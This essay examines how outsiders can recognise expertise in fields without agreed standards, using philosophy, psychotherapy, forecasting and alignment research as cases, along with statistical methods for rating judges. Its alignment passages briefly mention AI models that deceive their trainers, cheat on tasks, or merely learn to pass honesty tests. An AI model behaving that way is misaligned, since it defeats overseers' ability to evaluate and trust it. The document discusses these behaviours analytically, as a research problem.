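# Recognizing genuine expertise in fields without agreed standards of success

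## Experts, novices and fields without agreed standards

The problem of recognizing expertise is how people who lack some body of knowledge can tell who has it. Everyone faces this problem when choosing a doctor or a mechanic, and most people judge by results, such as whether the patient recovers or the car starts. In some fields results are little help, because the specialists themselves disagree about what would count as success. Philosophy is an old example, and a recent one is AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

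In Plato's *Charmides* (translated by Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks whether someone who is not a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. He is testing a definition of temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. This knowledge would be valuable because a city that had it could give every task to people who understood it. But Socrates argues that knowing about knowledge in general would reveal only that the doctor has some science or other. To find out whether it is medicine, the examiner has to judge whether the doctor speaks truly and acts rightly in cases of health and disease, and only someone trained in medicine can do that. Craftsmen can therefore recognize others in their own craft, but outsiders seem unable to.

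### Blind trust and the novice's position

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, reached a similar conclusion, starting from the observation that people believe far more than they could ever gather evidence for. On most subjects, a layperson has not done the relevant inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge the evidence it produces, and may not even understand that evidence. But the layperson can have good reason to believe that somebody else has good reasons, and Hardwig thought that this is enough to make a belief rational. Scientists rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained.

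Deferring to experts requires identifying them, however, and Hardwig conceded that someone who cannot follow an expert's reasons also cannot determine whether that person is an expert. Good questions will expose the more obvious quacks, but a patient who suspects a doctor of incompetence would generally have to know what doctors know to settle the matter. Asking other doctors only makes the chain of reliance longer. Hardwig also granted that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for choosing between them and must either suspend belief or form one on some nonrational basis. In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called the layperson's trust "at least partially blind", and then called it blind without the qualifier.

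That last detail comes from *Experts* (Goldman, 2001). Goldman objected to the word because it suggests that a layperson could never be justified in trusting one specialist over another. His counterexample is a juror who did not see the crime and has no independent opinion about what happened, but can learn whether each eyewitness was really at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Similarly, a person who lacks an expert's reasons may have other reasons for judging who is better placed to know. Goldman asked whether laypeople can judge intellectual experts in a comparable way, and examined five kinds of evidence, from the arguments experts give to their past records.

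Judging whether a novice has chosen well requires an idea of expertise that does not depend on reputation. Goldman defines an *objective expert* as someone who holds many more true beliefs about a field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because the majority may be badly wrong, the expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs by some absolute measure, though Goldman admits that this threshold is vague. The expert must be able to use this knowledge to answer new questions. A *reputational expert* is someone widely believed to be an objective expert, rightly or wrongly. The *novice/two-expert problem* arises when someone who cannot judge a subject has to choose between two putative experts who contradict each other.

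Goldman also distinguished a field's primary questions, which its researchers chiefly want to answer, from its secondary questions, which concern the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Two people may both know the literature thoroughly while one is largely right about the primary questions and the other largely wrong. Only the one who is right is an expert in the strong sense, though Goldman allowed a weaker sense that covers both.

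Later philosophers have questioned the definition. Grundmann, in a survey also called *Experts*, imagines Max, who knows no higher mathematics but can acquire any number of true mathematical beliefs by asking a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max is plainly no mathematician, so Grundmann concludes that an expert must be able to reason from the evidence, not merely relay what others have found. He also makes expertise relative to a time. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his own day, although schoolchildren now know things about astronomy that he did not. Franz Gall, the phrenologist, was never an expert, because nobody can competently read personality from the shape of a skull. Gall's case is more worrying for an outsider, since it shows that a person can lead a field in which expertise is impossible. Hardwig had guarded against this by writing that long inquiry makes a person's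 views more trustworthy provided that inquiry is an effective way of finding the answer, but in a disputed field the specialists may disagree about whether it is.

### Calibration

Goldman drew on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's 1993 account of how scientists estimate one another's reliability, which Kitcher calls calibration. In *direct calibration*, a scientist compares a colleague's claims with the scientist's own opinions on the same subject. A chemist who finds a colleague right about the twenty reactions they both know well has grounds for trusting the colleague about the next one. In *indirect calibration*, the scientist relies on the opinions of third parties whom the scientist has already calibrated directly. The chemist can thus judge a stranger in a neighboring specialty through people whose judgment has proved sound.

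Both procedures start from opinions about the subject itself. Indirect calibration adds a step, but the chain still begins with somebody comparing claims with their own beliefs. A novice either has no such beliefs or does not trust them enough to choose between specialists on that basis. Goldman therefore treats the novice's problem as different in kind from the problem experts face in judging each other, which is a more exact version of Plato's point about the craftsmen.

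Disagreement within a field also makes experts' judgments of one another less well calibrated. If two researchers start from opposed opinions, each will give low ratings to people the other rates highly, and will then use the people they still trust to assess everyone else. Each researcher's ratings can be internally consistent and still barely agree with the other's. An outsider who asks both for advice gets two lists of experts and lacks the subject knowledge to choose between them.

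### The period before a paradigm

A field without agreed standards is usually called pre-paradigmatic, a term that comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), as Jang recounts in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Kuhn denied that science grows by steadily accumulating facts. Researchers work inside a paradigm, a shared framework of concepts, methods and standards that determines what counts as a legitimate contribution. Sharkey (2025) describes the cycle in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. A new field has no consensus on any theory or body of facts. Eventually its researchers adopt one dominant approach and begin what Kuhn called normal science, solving puzzles with tools that everybody accepts. Results that do not fit accumulate until the field enters a crisis, and its members argue about fundamentals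 until they adopt a new paradigm.

In *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, Tan (2024) reports Kuhn's view that before a field has a paradigm, researchers gather facts more or less at random, and nobody can yet say which facts are important. Researchers in such a preparadigmatic field therefore share no methods, model results or standard of progress, so an outsider cannot find the experts by looking for people whose work is good by an accepted standard.

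A field can lack agreed standards in several ways, which need not occur together. Researchers may disagree about the goal, as when some want a theory that predicts and others want one that makes the world intelligible. An outsider can then at least ask which group is pursuing what the outsider cares about. Researchers may instead agree on the goal but disagree on methods. They can still be compared fairly if everyone will be able to recognize success, just as people who disagreed about how to build a flying machine could still see one fly. The hardest case for a novice is disagreement about what counts as progress. Researchers may share a goal, and even use similar tools, but dispute whether any particular result has brought the goal closer. The novice then can't rank them by their achievements, because each result counts as an achievement only by some researchers' standards.

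### Alignment research as a test case

Anyone trained in computing can check some parts of alignment research, but its most experienced people have disagreed about other parts for years. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly. A *fuzzy task*, such as saying what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output.

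Fuzzy does not always mean difficult to judge. Nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. The troublesome tasks are those that are fuzzy and on which human judgment also goes wrong in systematic ways. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has many of these, and they trace the reason to missing feedback. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can usually train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Researchers who want to know whether a very capable model would misbehave cannot safely put it where it could do serious harm and watch. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the substitutes reveal. In other words they often have no *ground truth*, no correct answer against which to check the judgment. (Bowkis and colleagues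 go on to argue that automated research could for this reason accumulate errors that nobody detects.)

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts kinds of research by how people can evaluate them. The easiest to evaluate are "number-go-up" problems, where the main question is whether some exact measure has improved. Next is what Carlsmith calls normal science, using Kuhn's phrase more loosely than Kuhn did. Evaluators in this group ask whether an experiment was informative and whether a hypothesis fits the data, or they check a proof. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because its methods of evaluation are strong and well established. The hardest to evaluate is conceptual research, where neither experiment nor formal proof is available when the work has to be evaluated. People judge it by thinking and arguing about it, and no later result shows who was right.

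| How people evaluate the work | Examples within alignment research |
|---|---|
| By an exact measure | Lowering the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks |
| By experiment or formal proof | Showing that a model fine-tuned on insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways |
| By thinking and argument alone | Identifying threats that no existing system yet poses; making the concept of an agent precise |

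The division depends on how work can be checked, regardless of what it demanded of the person who did it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough by any ordinary standard, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual because physicists could test it. Work can also change category. Some early arguments about AI systems that deceive their trainers could not be tested when people first made them, but experiments on newer models have begun to test them.

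Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of judging normal science but a weak one on conceptual research, citing the stubborn disagreements in philosophy, politics and forecasting the distant future. He adds that analytic philosophers agree a reasonable amount on what counts as good work, even where they agree much less on the answers. An outsider who consults such a field may therefore get reliable advice about who argues well but learn little about who is right.

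The two classifications do not match, because even an experiment in normal science involves fuzzy choices. Someone has to choose which behavior to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous result. Bowkis and colleagues point out that work that looks crisp is full of these small choices. A researcher's skill at the crisp parts is therefore easier to see than their skill at the fuzzy ones. The difference between crisp and fuzzy work already matters in practice. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) says that Anthropic's model Claude writes almost all the research code, and that fuzzy tasks such as research taste, the sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, may be a bottleneck.

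### Does "preparadigmatic" fit?

People in the field often call alignment preparadigmatic, though several of them dislike the word. Sharkey argues that one branch, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal workings, has always had a paradigm. It inherited this paradigm from neuroscience and older research on artificial networks, including the ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread across many neurons. It also borrowed methods, such as finding the inputs that most excite a given neuron, which is essentially what Hubel and Wiesel did with brains in 1959. It even inherited its standards for what counts as a contribution. Neuroscientists regarded the discovery of a human brain cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston as a contribution, and interpretability researchers regarded an artificial neuron for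 Donald Trump the same way.

Sharkey admits that the answer depends on how the branch is framed, and that it could fairly count as preparadigmatic if considered as a part of machine learning. Adam Shai, replying to the post, suspected that most people who use the word mean only that the field has no *good* paradigm yet. Another commenter asked what else to call a field with no satisfactory way to begin on the parts that really matter. This disagreement is largely about vocabulary, but Sharkey's examples do show that researchers can share concepts, methods and standards of publication and still doubt that they are making progress.

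Another objection is that alignment as a whole differs from the sciences Kuhn described. He wrote mostly about sciences that aim at discovery, whose early practitioners could disagree about what an explanation was supposed to achieve. Alignment researchers want to build an advanced AI system that is good for humanity, and they agree on this goal much more than Kuhn's early scientists agreed on theirs. They are confused about how to achieve it. On this view, a huge engineering project like the Apollo program is a better comparison than early physics. Those who raise this objection also doubt Kuhn's scheme itself, which they think has little clear support beyond the case studies in his book.

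Alignment researchers do seem to agree on a broad aim, but that makes it less easy to judge their expertise than one might hope. Apollo's engineers could fire an engine on a test stand and see whether it worked. Alignment researchers disagree about how much tests on present systems reveal about much more capable ones. If the tests reveal a lot, ordinary experiments will gradually show which researchers have bad ideas, and the field will come to look like any other young science. If they don't, a method can succeed on every existing model while its inventor is still wrong about the systems that matter most. Researchers on the two sides of this question will therefore disagree about whether a successful experiment is strong evidence of its author's competence or hardly any, even if they share the same aim.

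### Disagreement and the existence of experts

Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) sets out an argument that widespread disagreement can leave a field without experts. Suppose two specialists disagree, and each thinks the other is only as likely to be wrong as they are. Neither then has good reason to prefer their own view, so holding on to it is irrational, and an irrational belief is not knowledge. If expertise requires knowledge, a field where such disagreement is widespread has no experts.

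Lackey describes two ways a field could have experts despite deep disagreement. The first relies on Goldman's secondary questions. People who disagree completely about the morality of abortion mostly accept that the mother's rights and the moral status of the fetus are among the central issues, and a person may know those issues very well. But this is only the weak sort of expertise, which someone can have while being wrong about the main question. The second drops the requirement that experts know what they tell people. A doctor too modest to believe her own diagnoses might still give correct ones nearly every time. Similarly, one side in a divided field may be right, and its members may be giving reliable advice although they cannot convince their opponents. Disagreement therefore does not prove that a field has no experts. Gall's example shows that these arguments do not establish that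 a given field has them, either.

The disagreement mainly makes it harder for outsiders to find the experts. Specialists who dispute a field's main questions often dispute related ones too, including who is competent, and when they do, every check an outsider might use is also disputed. Lackey proposes that novices treat experts as advisors, whose testimony is evidence to weigh along with the rest, rather than as authorities, whose word replaces the novice's own reasons. With an authority, all that matters is picking a reliable one. With an advisor, other qualities also matter, such as whether the specialist explains the issues clearly and takes objections seriously. A novice can observe these qualities even when nobody can show who is right.

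This is sensible advice for a patient talking to a hospital ethicist, one of Lackey's own examples. It is less useful to someone who must act on a contested factual claim, such as whether a particular AI system is safe to release. Lackey accepts that a wholly unreliable person is not an expert, however well they explain things, and even a clear, open-minded specialist can be wrong about the one point the decision depends on.

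## When experience in a field produces real skill

A field can have specialists without any of them being good at the work, as phrenology did. So before comparing experts, an outsider should ask whether practice in the field could give anyone real skill.

### Regular cues and a chance to learn them

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree on this question but reached a joint answer in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They had started from opposite experiences. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of one plan, imagined how it would play out and went ahead if they saw no flaw. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform, but figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

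In their 2009 paper "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise," Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings back an answer stored in memory. This can produce good judgments only if the environment is regular, with cues that are reliably related to what happens next, and the person has a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

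Nurses in neonatal intensive care see regular patterns and have the chance to learn them. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock traders have little to learn from experience, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. People can still learn patterns when outcomes are uncertain, however. A good poker player loses many hands but learns which bets are favorable.

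People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

A person's confidence doesn't reliably show whether they have learned anything, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a skilled one. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make a person very sure. Kahneman himself remained convinced of his judgments about officer candidates after seeing figures that showed they were worthless. Weather forecasters and engineers do tend to know the limits of their competence,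 but they work in fields with standard methods and clear feedback. Outsiders rely on confidence most in fields that lack these, even though it is least informative there.

Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by asking their peers, a weakness that matters for fields without agreed standards. The method works tolerably well for firefighters, who can compare how far fires spread under different commanders. Where nobody can observe success, it would find only people with a reputation for expertise.

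### The tasks that experts do well

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers on thinking had studied experts in fields such as physics, where the object of study is stable. He listed the features that distinguish tasks experts do well from tasks they do badly.

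| Experts tend to perform well | Experts tend to perform badly |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | The thing judged changes |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern behavior |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree about it |
| Problems are fairly predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
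| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem divides into parts | The problem does not divide |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Professionals who performed well included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts were among those who performed badly, and nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. They add that both professionals and the people watching them find it hard to see where the real skill stops.

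The table is a useful checklist, but it does not show which features cause good performance. Some may result from expertise, since a field acquires decision aids after people have worked out how to make the decisions. A field can also gain these advantages over time. Metalworking began with few of those on the left and now has most of them.

A field can have regularities that its experts miss. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The rules were often wrong too, but they could capture weak patterns that people miss and apply them consistently. However, building such a rule requires many similar cases with known outcomes, which fields without ground truth do not have.

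### Weather forecasters and psychotherapists

Weather forecasters have close to ideal conditions for learning because they make similar predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities, which means that when they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. In field studies in the 1980s, Murphy and other colleagues found that feedback on past forecasts made later ones more reliable.

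Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that temperature and rain forecasts were highly accurate. The human forecasters beat an operational forecasting model of the time and roughly matched a simple statistical formula. These forecasters do less well with hail. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent indicator of forecast accuracy. Someone deciding how far to trust a forecast may therefore learn more from asking what it is about than who made it.

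Psychotherapists also see many cases and have long training, but experience seems to improve their skill much less. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), by Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, covers 170 therapists at the counseling center of a large American university. The therapists' records spanned 4.7 years on average and nearly 18 years at most. Their 6,591 patients rated their own distress on a questionnaire before each session, and the researchers compared each patient's first and last scores.

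In a study by Goldberg and colleagues, therapy patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations on average, about as much as patients in clinical trials. But therapists' results got slightly worse as they gained experience. Their patients' average improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations a year, which amounts to one fewer successful outcome for every 148 patients. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how distressed patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted and how much experience therapists already had. However, slightly fewer patients left after only one or two sessions as their therapists gained experience.

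The lack of any average gain matters more than this small decline. Results improved over time for 67 of the therapists, or 39 percent, but that doesn't reliably show how many learned something. Half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer in the data, and with so few, many trends would point upward by chance. A fuller statistical model did indicate that therapists' results changed differently over time, though these differences explained very little of the variation in patients' results. Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the study at a large German outpatient clinic and found largely no link between experience and results.

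These therapists did have feedback, since they could see their patients' scores at any time. A score can show that a patient is getting worse, but not which of the therapist's choices was a mistake or whether another approach would have worked better. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that improvement takes focused practice on particular errors, which ordinary clinical work seldom provides. The evidence for this is mixed. In *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists*, Chow, Miller and colleagues (2015) found that therapists who spent more time working on their skills had better results, but this part of the study had only 17 therapists. When Janse and colleagues tried to replicate the finding in 2022, the time therapists reported spending on learning did not predict their clients' results.

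More intensive supervision may help trainee therapists, though perhaps without making them experts. In his newsletter, Chow describes a 2026 study by Zumbul and Kivlighan of 45 trainees and 192 clients, in which supervisors reviewed recordings of sessions. Clients' distress fell as trainees accumulated hours, a small-to-moderate effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Yet trainees did no better with later clients than with earlier ones. Chow concludes that they learned how to help particular clients without becoming better therapists in general. Alternatively, clients may simply have improved over the course of a long therapy, which averaged 60 sessions, while their therapists' hours were also increasing.

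In a survey of more than 4,000 therapists that Goldberg and colleagues cite, most nevertheless felt that they had developed over their careers. Their treatment does help people, so it would be wrong to conclude that they have no skill. But a patient has little reason to prefer a therapist with twenty years of practice to one with five.

### Which parts of alignment research can teach

Some alignment work, like weather forecasting, provides clear and regular feedback. A researcher looking for ways around a current model's safeguards can try an attack, see at once whether it works and try another. Someone adjusting a training method to improve a fixed measure can likewise check whether each change helped. People should get better at these tasks with practice, so outsiders can reasonably treat long experience with them as evidence of skill.

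Interpreting the results is harder to learn. Bowkis and colleagues list several judgments researchers have to make, such as whether a finding will hold outside the experiment, and whether a model has improved on the property they care about or only on its measure. A researcher may learn the answer when somebody repeats the work in another setting or a deployed model misbehaves. By then the model and the methods have often changed, so it is unclear which judgment was wrong, much as it is for a therapist looking at a falling score.

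Feedback may even mislead, as it did for the typhoid doctor. Suppose a developer trains a model until it passes a test of honesty. The model may have become honest, or it may have only learned to pass that test. The score is the same either way, so a run of such successes would make the developer more confident but not better at training honest models.

Researchers must also combine many findings into one judgment about whether a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think the main difficulty is that the findings can share errors. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will miss it only 1 percent of the time, but if a shared flaw makes them always fail together, both will miss it 10 percent of the time. Practicing the skill of estimating that overlap would require a set of past cases in which someone eventually found out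 whether the model was dangerous.

Researchers have the least opportunity to learn from experience when they make claims about much more capable future systems. New models arrive one generation at a time and each differs from the last, so researchers get little practice even from the predictions they can test. Other sciences have recovered from long periods of shared error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. But if a mistake leads someone to release a dangerous system, there may be no time to recover.

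Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters facing a fire in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters' experience is real, but it comes from other fires. An alignment researcher with an excellent record on current models may be in the same position when judging a far more capable one.

The two conditions apply to intuition, but people can also reason about things they have never practiced. Engineers can calculate how a new bridge will carry its load because others have tested the physics. Alignment researchers have no comparably tested theory of how very capable systems will behave, so on these questions they depend heavily on argument.

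### Can there be experts in argument?

Philosophers rarely learn from events that their conclusions were wrong. One reply to Kahneman and Klein is that philosophers can still get feedback on their arguments. A colleague may point out an invalid step within minutes, or produce a counterexample that the philosopher has to accept. The rules of logic are also perfectly regular. By Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, then, philosophers should be able to become skilled at finding gaps in arguments and drawing useful distinctions.

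Some evidence suggests that philosophers think more carefully than other people. Livengood and colleagues, in *Philosophical Temperament* (2010), gave more than 4,000 people a short test whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Philosophers did better than others with similar levels of education. The study cannot show whether philosophy made them more careful or attracted people who already were.

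Philosophers often use their judgments about whether an act in an imagined case is wrong as evidence for their theories. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether training makes these judgments more stable. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. In a typical pair, one scenario involves diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and the other involves pushing someone in front of the trolley to save the five. Order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the comparison groups'. It also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterward, so the effect extended beyond quick reactions to single cases.

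In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers' biases came from careless answers. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of the order of the cases, or of whether the wording emphasized lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues tested were no more resistant to these effects. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases. The ethicists were still subject to some of them but had a small advantage in certain cases.

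These experiments count against the idea that long practice makes a philosopher's sense of what is plausible trustworthy in itself. They did not test whether philosophers are better at constructing or criticizing arguments, and a pause during a survey is much shorter than the years a philosopher may spend on a book. The distinction between judging plausibility and judging arguments is also useful with a researcher who argues about future AI systems. The researcher may be very good at showing that an opponent's conclusion does not follow, because other people can correct such mistakes. But if the researcher's own case rests on a premise that merely seems likely, years of thinking about the subject add much less support.

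## Measuring judges when the right answers are unknown

The trolley experiments exposed a fault in philosophers' judgments even though nobody knew the right answers. If someone's verdict on a case changes with the order of the cases, something besides the case is influencing it. Several statistical methods extend this idea by rating judges on patterns in their answers. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the unknown right answers and gives misleading results where that assumption is false.

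### Consistency within one judge

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index assumes that any competent judge should give different ratings to cases that differ and similar ratings to the same case on different occasions. The judge rates every case at least twice. The index is the variation between cases divided by the variation between repeated ratings of the same case, so a high number means that the judge separates the cases clearly and consistently.

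Suppose two judges rate three research proposals from 1 to 10, and rate them again a month later.

| Proposal | Judge A's two ratings | Judge B's two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 9 | 8, 4 |
| Second | 5, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Third | 2, 3 | 3, 5 |

Judge A's averages for the three proposals are 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5, and the overall average is 5.5. The squared distances from the overall average add up to 18. Multiplying that sum by two (the number of ratings per proposal) and dividing by two (one less than the number of proposals) gives a variation between proposals of 18. Within each proposal, both of A's ratings lie 0.5 from their average. These six squared distances add up to 1.5, and dividing by three, one for each repeated rating, gives a variation within proposals of 0.5. Judge A's index is 18 divided by 0.5, or 36. The same steps for Judge B give 2 divided by 4, or 0.5.

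A third judge gives the first proposal 2 and 3, the second 5 and 6, and the third 8 and 9. This judge also scores 36, but ranks the proposals in the opposite order from Judge A. At least one of them is badly wrong, and the index cannot show which. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and human behavior but whose predictions bear no relation to what happens. Such an astrologer could score very well on the index, as could a reviewer who rates proposals by length.

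A computer program that gives the proposals 8, 5 and 2 both times has no variation between repeated ratings, so calculating its index would require dividing by zero. As the differences between repeated ratings shrink towards zero, the index grows without limit, even if the program only counts words. People can gain a similar advantage by remembering their earlier ratings, which is easy with an unusual research proposal.

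The index follows accuracy to some extent where people can check both. When twelve experienced golfers putted toward targets, their ranking on the index correlated at 0.68 with their ranking for accuracy. How closely each golfer matched the group's average shot was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.89. But Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, found no significant difference in index scores between qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the risk in weather scenarios. The index may have missed the pilots' expertise, or flying may not teach people to rate written scenarios. Deciding between these explanations would require another measure of who judged the risks well.

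### Working out error rates from agreement

With several judges, an analyst can compare their answers with one another. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for doing this with medical records, where the true answer to a question about a patient may be unavailable. The method uses a table of the category each judge chose for each case. It estimates the probability of each possible answer to each case and how often each judge mistakes one category for another.

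The calculation starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority's choice, and counts how often each judge disagrees with it. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates, and uses the new answers to revise the error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The model assumes that judges make their errors independently: once the true answer to a case is fixed, one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. A simplified version shows how much follows from this. Suppose three judges sort proposals into sound and flawed, and each is equally accurate on both kinds. Define a judge's skill as twice their accuracy minus one, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1. If two judges' errors are independent, then:

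2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (first judge's skill) × (second judge's skill)

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown skills. Suppose A and B agree on 74 percent of proposals, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. The products of their skills are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the judges do better than guessing, the only solution is skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for A, B and C, which correspond to accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent. The analyst can work this out without knowing any of the correct answers. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for three medical tests under the same assumption, and warns that the estimates "clearly have no basis when it fails".

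Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 proposals are sound. Judge C classifies them all correctly. Judges A and B approve every sound proposal but also approve the same 20 flawed ones, perhaps because one copied the other or because the same teachers taught them a mistaken test. A and B agree on everything, and each agrees with C on 80 percent of proposals. The products are now 1, 0.6 and 0.6, so the calculation gives A and B an accuracy of 100 percent and C an accuracy of 80 percent, when in fact A and B are 80 percent accurate and C is 100 percent accurate.

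The full Dawid-Skene model allows different error rates for sound and flawed proposals, but it gives the same result. If A and B had each approved 40 percent of the flawed proposals independently, they should have disagreed on about 24 of the 50. They never disagreed, and because the model assumes that judges err independently, the best explanation under it is that they never made a mistake. Adding more judges who share the error would only make the mistaken answer look more certain, and those judges would get excellent ratings too.

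### Answers more popular than people expect

Methods that rely on agreement can also undervalue someone who knows something the others do not. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person to answer a question and estimate what share of the others will give each answer. The analyst averages these estimates and picks the answer whose actual share is higher than its predicted share. This method needs only one question, whereas the Dawid-Skene model needs judgments on many cases.

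*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross et al., 2020) illustrates the method by asking whether Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles. Most people think it is, because most of Nevada is east of most of California, but Reno is actually farther west. Suppose 30 percent of people know this and expect only 15 percent of others to say "west", while the remaining 70 percent expect 10 percent to say "west". The average prediction for "west" is then 11.5 percent. Because the actual share is well above that, at 30 percent, the method picks "west" even though most people said "east".

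Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work by imagining two possible worlds. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Suppose 60 percent say yes in the actual world, and 90 percent would say yes in a world where it was the capital. People who know these percentages, but not which world they live in, will predict that between 60 and 90 percent say yes. The actual share, 60 percent, is lower than they predict, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

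Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals and 14 percent for general knowledge. Art professionals tended to price paintings too low because they knew expensive ones are rare. For a painting worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30 percent chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, while a majority of the panel did so 10 percent of the time. The method in effect accepted the higher price when about a quarter of the panel chose it.

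The gains were smaller when Rutchick and colleagues asked people to predict future events.

| Events predicted | People | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Students with high quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 election races | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 election races | Participants with high quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
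| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Among high scorers, the method beat a majority vote by two and a half football games (a tie counted as half) and three and a half election races. The researchers also needed quizzes with known answers to find these people, and such quizzes are much easier to make for football than for a field whose basic claims are in dispute.

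The method can fail even if everyone answers honestly. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong. The method can also favor a mistaken minority whose members know they are a minority. Suppose 20 percent of a field's researchers hold an eccentric theory and expect 15 percent of their colleagues to share it, while everyone else expects 5 percent. The average prediction is 7 percent, so the theory is surprisingly popular whether or not it is true. The mathematical guarantee excludes this case because it holds only if people reason correctly from shared background knowledge, an assumption that is hard to justify in a divided field.

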